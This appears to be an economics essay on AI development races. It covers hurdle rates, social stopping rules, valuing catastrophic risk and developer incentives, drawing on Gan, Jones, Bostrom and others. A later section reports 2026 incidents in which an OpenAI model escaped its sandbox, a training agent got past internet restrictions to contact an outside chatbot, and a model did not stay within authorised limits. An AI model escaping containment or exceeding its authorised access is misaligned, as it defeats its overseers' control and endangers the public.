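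Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Delay usually helps because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. In the main calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by about 64%.

Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, the total hazard over the whole period. At full speed, the value is 8.3% a month, or 0.083 in cumulative hazard, so a month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Each further month is worth less, and the laboratories refuse to wait any longer once the value falls to a level Gan calls the hurdle.

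Under a common rule, all three laboratories wait together, so delay doesn't affect who wins. The hurdle is then only the discount rate of 0.25% a month, which is the cost of receiving all future profits a month later.

A laboratory deciding alone has a much higher hurdle, for two reasons.

1. It wants a head start. One month's lead raises its chance of winning the commercial prize from 33.3% to about 35%. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times the rest of a laboratory's business, so this gain is worth 2.5% of everything the laboratory has at stake. With the discount rate, each month saved is worth 2.75%.
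2. By waiting alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together. Its rivals become safer too, but it ignores that. A month of delay therefore has to be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the laboratory will accept it.

Gan calls the second effect the hazard externality. Like the first, it is a harm that the laboratories do to one another, and despite its name it doesn't include harm to the public.

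### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

We can remove these two forces separately to see how much each one matters.

| What drives the laboratories | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest for the prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
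| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan gives all these figures except the 37 months, which follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

If we remove the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If we remove the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Counting only a third of the benefit of waiting matters much more when a laboratory also has a lot to gain from going faster.

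The figures also depend heavily on assumptions. Gan describes them as a scenario, not an estimate of the real danger. The 18 months comes from the same AI Futures Project example as the 75%. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other forces don't explain.

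The common rule cuts research to 0.06% of computing power, but this is less extreme than it looks because computing power in the model doubles every six months, however slowly the laboratories develop AI. By month 69, they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so 0.06% of it would be more than their entire starting supply. If computing power grew more slowly because laboratories earned less from new AI models, the calculation would change.

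### When the danger is lower

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing laboratory's hurdle is only 1.7%, and the contest explains less of the race. Removing the contest before the hazard externality closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, and removing it afterwards closes 20%. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality now accounts for more of the gap than the contest does. Under the common rule, which is also less strict, research falls to 0.72% of computing power and the takeoff takes about 48 months.

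Below about 11.8%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even with no prize for arriving first. Someone who accepts the 5 to 10% medians from surveys of AI researchers therefore can't use this calibration to measure how much the race matters.

### Does a crowded race go faster?

The models differ on whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the racing hurdle is 5.0% with two laboratories, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing an industry among more firms makes it faster and more dangerous. But in Polborn's earlier model, a race is most dangerous with two competitors when the prize is small compared with the loss. In the example above, the left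 side of the formula falls from 0.024 with two competitors to 0.009 with ten.

Part of the difference comes from how much danger each model assumes one competitor adds. In Polborn's model, a competitor that goes further than the others raises the risk by the full amount, however many competitors there are. When there are more competitors, a slightly better technology is also less likely to decide who wins. In Gan's main version, each laboratory contributes only its share of the industry's hazard, so its own restraint matters less as the industry grows. When Gan instead gives every laboratory a fixed amount of hazard, each one may slow down as more join, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates.

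One laboratory's restraint achieves little. If one of the three laboratories in Gan's model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring.

### What a perfect agreement would still ignore

Gan says that the common rule isn't a social optimum. It maximises what the laboratories can expect to have at the end of the takeoff period, so it leaves out customers' gains and the public's losses in a catastrophe. We can extend the model to include outsiders, although Gan doesn't.

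Some of what would survive depends on when advanced AI arrives, such as laboratories' profits and new medical treatments. Let G be the present value of that part. The rest, A, doesn't depend on AI's arrival. It includes the lives that people would have had anyway. The expected total is then

(chance of survival) × (A + G).

Another month of delay makes it more likely that A and G both survive, but it postpones only G. The cost of waiting is therefore r on the part that depends on AI, and nothing on the rest. As a share of everything at stake, that makes the hurdle

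r × G/(A + G).

If A and G are equal, the hurdle is half of 0.25%, or 0.125% a month. With Gan's main calibration, the takeoff period would then last about 78 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be a little over 4%. If A were nine times as large as G, the hurdle would be 0.025%. Even a perfect agreement among the laboratories can therefore be too fast for everyone else. (This treats A as a fixed amount that a catastrophe would destroy in full whenever it came.)

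Still, in the equal case, the agreement would achieve most of what outsiders want. It would extend the takeoff from 18 months to 69, and taking outsiders into account would add only about nine more. Most of the danger in this calibration comes from the laboratories' failure to agree, and they would want to remove most of that danger for their own sake.

An agreement can lower laboratories' hurdle to the common rule's 0.25% even if they give outsiders no weight. Without an agreement, laboratories would find it much harder to reach that level by caring about outsiders. If each laboratory counted outsiders' A as well as its own business but still competed for the prize, it would have to weight A about 32 times as heavily as its own business to lower its hurdle from 8.3% to 0.25%.

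Larger gains from AI increase G, which raises the social hurdle back up. But they can't raise it above 0.25%, because a catastrophe would destroy those gains while delay only postpones them. Going faster than the laboratories' common rule would be justified only if delay caused permanent losses.

Deaths are the clearest example. If 1% of the people who would have benefited from AI die each year before it arrives, the value of G falls by a further 0.083% for each month of delay. The hurdle becomes about 0.33% multiplied by the share of the total that depends on AI. The hurdle is then higher than 0.25% only if that share is more than three-quarters.

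Delay could also benefit customers in the meantime. Under the common rule, about 95% of the laboratories' computing power would go to customers, compared with 45% in a race. Gan gives this no value and notes that the model can't show whether customers would be better off overall, because it has no prices or demand. They would have more access to existing models but would wait years longer for better ones.

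## What values to put on outsiders' losses and gains

The social stopping rule depends on how much outsiders would lose in a disaster and how fast that loss grows as AI improves. The running example used made-up amounts. Economists can estimate real ones from what innovators earn and from the pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. But they didn't develop these methods for a technology that might kill everyone, and applying them to one requires ethical choices that data can't settle.

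### How much of an innovation's value reaches outsiders

Consumer surplus, the benefit customers get beyond what they pay, is usually outsiders' largest gain from a new technology, because innovators rarely keep their advantage for long.

Suppose a firm finds a way to make a product for $90 instead of $100. While no other firm can do this, it can charge just under $100 and keep nearly all the saving. Once rivals copy the method, the price falls to $90 and customers get the whole saving from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, a two-year lead would give the innovator about 10% of the total value of the saving.

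The real share seems to be even smaller. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) studied US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the social returns from technological advances. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a blog post about the paper, gives the figure as 2.2%. In the simple example, a 2.2% share corresponds to a lead of just over five months.

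If AI developers also kept 2.2% of the total gains, outsiders would gain about 44 times as much as the industry. This large surplus would justify going further than the firms want only if it grew proportionally faster than profit. If outsiders' surplus is always 44 times industry profit, total value grows at the same proportional rate as profit, so the social stopping point is 4.02, the same as the firms' preferred common cap.

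The size of the surplus matters more when outsiders also have a fixed stake to lose. If outsiders gain nothing from development, a fixed stake of 20 is enough to rule it out. If they gain a surplus of 44 times profit, the social stopping point with the same stake is 3.82, because the stake is then a small part of the total.

The 2.2% figure is an average over half a century of very different innovations, so it may not apply to AI. An AI developer might keep more of the value it creates if it can keep its best model private and charge for access, or less if rivals catch up within months. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's paper, suggests that investors' overestimates of what innovators could keep may have contributed to the bubble in internet-era shares.

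Outsiders can also gain from knowledge spillovers, which happen when one firm's research helps others make discoveries. These gains are hard to measure because a firm's research also takes customers from its competitors. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects in a 2013 study of US firms. They used patents to identify firms working on similar technologies and sales to identify firms competing in the same markets, then used changes in research tax incentives to test whether one firm's spending affected the others. The gains from spillovers were larger than the losses to competitors. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated the social return on research at about 55% and the private return at about 21%.

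Those numbers are also hard to apply to AI. Leading AI developers work on similar technologies and sell to the same customers, so both effects could be unusually strong. Spillovers between them can also have a downside, because a discovery that helps other developers build more capable systems may bring the next dangerous capability closer. A planner should avoid counting the same gain twice, since much of what spills over to a competitor eventually reaches customers as lower prices.

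### The price of a small risk of death

Economists usually value deaths with the value of a statistical life, or VSL. Suppose workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year for $1,000 more in annual pay. Ten thousand of them would receive $10 million a year in total, and on average one more of them would die, so their VSL is $10 million. The VSL describes how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would accept for certain death.

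Estimates from wages have well-known problems. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, dangerous jobs may be unpleasant in other ways, and people who take them may be less afraid of dying than most people.

The working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

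For a small risk, a planner can just multiply. A one-off 1-in-10,000 risk to 340 million Americans would cost $1,000 each, or $340 billion. But for a 10% risk, the same method gives $340 trillion, more than ten times what the US economy produces in a year. Americans couldn't pay that much, so the figure can't be what they would pay to avoid the risk.

To value large risks, we need to know how well-being depends on consumption. One of the formulas Jones uses is

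u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption relative to today's average and death counts as 0. This is the case where risk aversion, θ, is 2. Someone with average consumption has a well-being of 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. The 7 comes from the VSL, because it makes a year of life worth six years of consumption at today's average.

The table uses this formula to value a single, immediate risk of death. Each amount is a share of average consumption, paid or received every year from then on.

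| Chance of death | VSL multiplied up | Most a person would pay to avoid it | Least a person would accept to face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 20% | 120% | 55% | No amount is enough |

The three methods agree for small risks but not for larger ones. People would accept a 10% risk only if their consumption tripled, but would pay at most 37.5% of their consumption to avoid it. No amount of money would compensate them for a risk above one in seven, or about 14%, because even unlimited wealth would raise their well-being only from 6 to 7.

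Extinction may also be worse than the deaths it involves. Jones points out that his planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think the 10% chance of extinction is worse.

### Can a possible loss be infinitely bad?

In a 2009 paper on climate change, Martin Weitzman showed that under some assumptions a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else. This result, which he called the dismal theorem, assumes a probability distribution with a "fat tail", in which worse outcomes become less likely only slowly, and a measure of well-being that can fall without limit. Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural when we have little experience of the extremes.

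For example, suppose well-being is −1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of today's level. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. Each possibility is ten times less likely than the one before but about ten times as bad. Each adds about 0.1 to the expected loss, and since the list never ends, the total is infinite. It would then be worth giving up almost everything today to reduce the danger slightly.

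William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, among others, replied that losses have a limit. If nothing is worse than death, a person with a well-being of 6 can lose no more than 6. The chances in the example add up to about 1.1%, so the expected loss is at most about 0.07. This is a good answer to the problem of infinite expected loss, but the result then depends on the limit. Weitzman accepted that some limit exists, but argued that the recommended policy could change a great deal depending on which one an economist chose.

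Capping each person's loss doesn't cap the total loss if the number of possible future people is unlimited. A planner weighing extinction therefore still has to decide how much those people count.

### Trading growth against extinction

In Jones's first model, a planner chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. Consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, and the hazard rate is δ. The planner maximizes expected well-being, which is the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being of everyone who survives.

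The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ. This is the social stopping rule in another form, because the growth rate of well-being is g divided by that value. If growth is 10% a year and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, well-being initially grows by about 1.7% a year, so running the AI is worthwhile at a hazard of 1% but not at 2%.

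Jones says the two hazard rates are made up. At 1%, the result depends heavily on θ.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. When θ is 1, that happens slowly, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make the survivors 55 times richer. When θ is 2, the planner accepts no further risk once consumption has risen by 57%.

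*The Economics of p(doom)* cautions that the usual formula assumes θ, the number describing how people spread consumption over their lives, also describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept. But being willing to save now and spend later doesn't imply being willing to risk everyone's life. The paper also notes that a few people with unusually low risk aversion may make the decision to deploy advanced AI. A θ of 1 or less may therefore be more useful for predicting what will happen than for deciding what should happen.

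### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones considers a single decision to adopt AI, which either raises consumption growth from 2% a year to 10% or kills everyone at once. When θ is 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI would also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the planner accepts up to 29%. When θ is 3, the same change raises the limit from 1.9% to 26.5%.

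The difference is so large because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Living twice as long at a well-being of 6 is worth twice as much, but no increase in consumption can raise well-being above 7.

This depends on an assumption about births. In another of Jones's examples, the planner adds up everyone's well-being without discounting the future, and the same number of people are born each year. Doubling life expectancy then eventually doubles the population, so the planner would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it. If people instead had half as many children, so that the population stayed the same size, the same planner would accept no risk, because the total number of years lived wouldn't change. Someone who cares about how long each person lives would still see a large benefit.

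### How much do later generations count?

At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts for as much as 20 deaths a century from now. Some good reasons to discount are that future people may be richer, which would make an extra dollar worth less to them, or may never exist. Giving the same suffering less weight only because it happens later is much harder to justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention the long dispute over this in climate economics, where Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% a year for pure impatience and Nordhaus preferred a higher one.

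The discount rate cancelled out of the social stopping rule for transition risk, but it matters in Jones's second model because adopting AI changes when people receive their benefits. We can work out how much it matters by taking the extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption unlimited, again with θ equal to 2.

Let R be the effective discount rate, which combines impatience with birth and death rates. If AI succeeds, well-being is 7 forever, which is worth 7/R. Without AI, well-being is 7 minus a shortfall that starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as the economy grows. That is worth

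7/R − 1/(R + 0.02).

AI is worth the risk if the chance of survival multiplied by 7/R is larger than this. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

R/(7(R + 0.02)).

At an effective discount rate of 2%, the acceptable risk is 0.02/0.28, or about 7.1%. Lowering only the discount rate, to 0.55%, more than halves the acceptable risk, to about 3.1%. A more patient planner accepts less risk because they give more weight to the long future that could be lost, and to the fact that ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the same benefits without AI.

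If AI also halves the death rate, R falls by half a percentage point when it succeeds, and patience has the opposite effect.

| Effective discount rate without AI | Acceptable risk if lives stay the same length | Acceptable risk if lives double in length |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% |

Jones gives the first and last rows, and the middle row uses the same method. In this model, people who care more about the distant future should be more cautious about AI if it mainly makes people richer, and much less cautious if it mainly keeps them alive. The 91% depends on a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once fewer people die.

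### Wealth as a way to buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a richer society can pay for more safety, an effect that neither Jones's models nor estimates of consumer surplus include. In the 2024 version of their paper, a planner can give up some consumption to lower the hazard rate. When people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, extra consumption is worth so little that the planner spends more and more on safety, and the hazard rate falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this change in earlier models as a "pivot to safety".

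In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if θ is above 1. At 1 or below, people still want more consumption so much that the danger never falls fast enough. The same assumption that makes Jones's planner wary of AI therefore makes economic growth safer in the long run.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a θ of 1.5 and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard begins to fall after about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. A ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years.

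This benefit to outsiders is real but small, and it applies to state risk. Under transition risk, faster progress can raise or lower the total risk. The largest benefits also depend on governments choosing good safety policies, so the model does not support leaving AI unregulated.

### Counting deaths during a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that while safety researchers work, about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a much more capable AI might cure. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

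His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately raises their life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% isn't Bostrom's recommendation, because people could also wait until the technology is safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. His formula implies launching once that chance has fallen to

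(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the death rate is 1 in 40 now and 1 in 1,400 later, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes a little over nine years.

A discount rate of 3% lowers the acceptable risk to about 15% and lengthens the wait before launch to 11 years, because people care less about the centuries they might gain. But if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour launching sooner. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the risk would have to fall to about 6%, which would take almost 20 years. The case for a short delay therefore depends heavily on the hope of radical life extension.

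Bostrom also thinks a pause is most useful once the system exists but before its full release, when researchers can study it directly. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The biggest assumption is that only people alive today count. Suppose a planner instead cared only about whether humanity gets a long and good future, regardless of who lives to see it. Ordinary deaths would no longer be a reason to hurry, because new generations replace the old. The cost of waiting would be the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and safety improves at the same rate as before, the planner should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to

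0.001/(0.001 + r), or about 0.9%.

Starting from 50%, that would take about 38 years. Changing who counts has cut the acceptable risk by a factor of 20.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds a similar difference: risks of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger ones. In reply to a critic of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it might be part of a better view. That seems reasonable, since most people care both about those who are dying now and about whether humanity survives. If the other assumptions hold, a sensible delay probably lies between nine and 38 years.

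### Rich and poor

A planner must also choose whether to measure losses in money or well-being. With the formula 7 − 1/c, the two measures give very different results for people with different incomes.

| Consumption per year | Well-being lost per year by dying | Money value of a year of life | Highest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.0 | $50,000 | 29% |
| $40,000 | 6.0 | $240,000 | 14% |
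| $80,000 | 6.5 | $1,040,000 | 7% |

The richest person's year of life is worth about 21 times as much as the poorest person's when measured in money, but only 1.3 times as much when measured in well-being. A planner who uses each person's own value of a statistical life (VSL) would therefore give very little weight to deaths in poor countries, mainly because people there have less money to spend on safety. Using a single VSL for everyone avoids this.

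The last column shows that poorer people have more reason to gamble on AI. Bostrom makes a similar argument about people who are old or ill, since they may die before a safer system arrives. So if a planner gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier.

But that assumes the worst-off would receive a fair share of the benefits. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves that question out of his paper. Someone in a country without an AI industry would face the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco, possibly for a much smaller reward.

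### Can gains to some justify risks to others?

Economists often approve of a change if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test, versions of which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A government using this test can build a useful road without first getting the agreement of everyone affected by the traffic noise.

Under Kaldor's version, a change passes if the winners could pay the losers enough to accept it. Under Hicks's version, it passes if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give it up. The two usually give the same result when losses are small, but Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that they can conflict. The conflict is easy to see when the loss is a large risk of death.

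Suppose a race exposes outsiders to a 10% risk of death, and the developers would gain an amount equal to all of the outsiders' present consumption. The race fails Kaldor's version of the test because outsiders would need an extra 200% of their consumption to accept the risk (see the earlier table), and the developers gain only 100%. It passes Hicks's version because outsiders could offer the developers at most 37.5% of their consumption to stop. Which version applies depends on whether the public has a right to be safe or the developers have a right to continue.

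Amartya Sen objected more generally that if the winners do compensate the losers, everyone is better off and nobody needs a special test, and if they don't, the losers get little comfort from knowing that the winners could have. The objection applies especially to extinction, since nobody would be left to receive a payment afterwards. Compensation would have to come in advance, and above a 14% risk, no payment would be large enough for a person with average consumption and a θ of 2.

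Adding up years of life has the same problem. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe could be read as the expected share of people who would die. Taken literally, his simplest calculation would then favor a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. A planner who compared only averages would have no reason to object. Bostrom's later models do allow for diminishing value in extra years of life, and in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that the paper leaves out other important factors.

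A shared risk is easier to defend than one that some people impose on others, because each person who faces it might also benefit. People may still disagree about whether to take it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he should have more to gain than most from a cure for ageing, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65. A developer that launches a dangerous system makes the choice for everyone, whereas a patient can refuse surgery even if the average patient would benefit.

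## Whether developers already take society into account

In race models, developers weigh only their own payoffs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes real AI companies as capturing large private gains while other people bear part of the harm. But the people who run these companies often say they care about more than profit, and in 2026 two of the leading developers slowed some of their work. If developers already count part of what outsiders could lose, profit-based models may put developers' stopping points too high.

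Suppose a developer gives each dollar of outsiders' losses a weight of w relative to a dollar of its own profit. Profit-based models set w to 0, and a social planner would set it to 1. The stopping point depends on w times the size of the loss, so a developer that gives a loss of 20 a weight of 0.1 behaves like one that gives full weight to a loss of 2.

Even a tiny weight on harm to outsiders matters for the worst disasters. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. An extra 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that killed everyone would cost a company of that size $200 million in expected value. Based on what people pay to avoid small risks, the same danger would cost Americans alone about $340 billion, or 1,700 times as much. If the company gave this harm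 a weight of just 0.06%, the loss it counts would roughly double. The same weight would make almost no difference for a smaller harm, such as a break-in at another firm.

### What the decision-makers want, and what they could lose

A founder who cared about strangers as much as about the company's owners would have a w of 1. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2017, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In November 2026 he called for limits on how far AI should surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports him saying that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more.

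Such statements are easy to make, and a founder who believes them still needs money from investors to stay in the race. Caring about outsiders also means caring about what they could gain from AI, which is a reason to want it sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A catastrophe would also harm developers' leaders. Under the well-being formula used earlier, 7 − 1/c, an executive who spends $40 million a year, a thousand times average consumption, has a well-being of 6.999. Unlimited wealth would raise that only to 7, so it would justify at most a 1-in-7,000 chance of death. The profit-maximising firm in the running example accepted a 68% chance of disaster, so a completely selfish executive could be far more cautious than the firm.

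This restraint requires no concern for outsiders, because the disaster would kill the executive along with everyone else. It has no effect on harms that the executive would escape, such as other people's job losses. It is also weaker if the executive hopes that AI will extend life. If each year counts equally, doubling the years someone has left could justify up to a 50% risk of death. And an executive who expects a rival to cause the disaster anyway gains no safety by stopping alone.

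Infobae also reports that an Anthropic safety lead put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Under the formula above, pay can't explain why a well-off person with that belief would help build AI. They may hope for very large benefits, or think staying makes the outcome safer.

### Company structures and investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of others it affects. The directors could give outsiders a large weight, but they have wide discretion. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, so a member of the public who thinks the company is moving too fast cannot.

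OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a stronger claim to represent outsiders, because its founding articles commit it to ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control of its business after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general can act for the public when a charity neglects its purpose, but they are better placed to review a change in corporate structure than to judge whether a training run is too dangerous. The nonprofit also owns shares in the company it controls, so it loses money when the company pauses.

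Investors who own shares in every company might push an AI developer to consider a different part of the loss, the damage to other companies. Suppose the developer makes up 2% of the stock market and a fund owns the same share of every company. A disaster that destroyed all of them would cost the fund 50 times what it would lose on the developer alone. The fund would also care about harm to the developer's rivals, since it owns shares in them too.

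But these investors count only the losses that would reduce the value of their shares. They could even gain if AI replaced workers and other companies kept the savings. They would also have to persuade the people who run the developer, because a fund with a small stake can't set its training schedule.

### Reputation and expected regulation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how reputation can spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

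Pressure from recruits and customers can make a developer act as if it cared about outsiders, but only as far as those groups notice the harm and respond to it. A public safety report is more likely to win recruits than a private decision not to run a dangerous experiment. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that it may be hard to hold any one company responsible for diffuse harms, such as a loss of trust in online sources. Future generations can't penalise a company for the harm it does them.

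Developers that expect regulation may also be more careful, because an incident could make the new rules stricter. This became more relevant in late 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may try to pass AI legislation, though the White House could resist.

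A developer that worries about regulation, though, counts what it would lose under the rules, which may have little to do with what victims would lose. A month-long ban might hurt a company more than a minor break-in would hurt its victim, but far less than a pandemic would hurt the public. No regulator would survive an extinction, so only rules already in force could have any effect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

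*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI said the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the large run on 28 August.

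A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training got past internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then paused most other work on its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

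Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

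Amodei's first essay on pacing followed in September. It set out three steps, but Anthropic committed on its own only to the first, letting independent evaluators work inside the company. The other two depended on rival companies and governments. As Infobae points out, the first step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

In November, Anthropic slowed down on its own, delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier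 model for research on making later models more capable.

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. The company said that September's pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and called for safety standards that wouldn't put more careful companies at a disadvantage. It added that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it.

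Some employees had asked for a slower pace too. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter, signed by over 1,300 computer scientists, that asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace frontier AI. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one reader's distinction between pausing, which means stepping on the brakes, and pacing, which means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. On this reading, most signatories wanted AI products to keep improving but worried about a sudden acceleration.

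The letter is better evidence of what staff want than of what their employers will do, because the signers didn't have to stop work and were asking the government to act.

### Why a pause doesn't reveal a motive

A developer that cared only about profit might have taken any of these steps. Anthropic used its delay partly to make its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, harder to steal. A theft could endanger the public, but it would also give a competitor the company's most valuable product. A model that ignores its instructions could lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so OpenAI had reason to shelve its model even if it didn't care about harm to outsiders.

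Developers may also have practical reasons to pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI discussed a pause with its staff in the same month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. A pause in training frees computers to serve customers, so it may have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to, though this doesn't show that the safety concerns were insincere.

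Even a costly pause isn't enough to tell whether a developer cares about the public or is selfish but more worried about its technology. In Li Gan's model of three laboratories, a laboratory loses about 2.75% of everything it has at stake for each month of delay. If a six-week pause in training makes it arrive six weeks later, it loses about 3.8%. A laboratory that cares only about itself would accept that loss if the pause made its business at least 3.8% more likely to survive. A laboratory that also counted a loss to outsiders nine times as large as its own would accept it for an improvement of about 0.4%.

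The same problem applies to Anthropic's February policy. A profit-seeking firm wouldn't want to pause while a rival caught up, but a firm that cared about everyone might also refuse to pause if it thought the rival would take its place.

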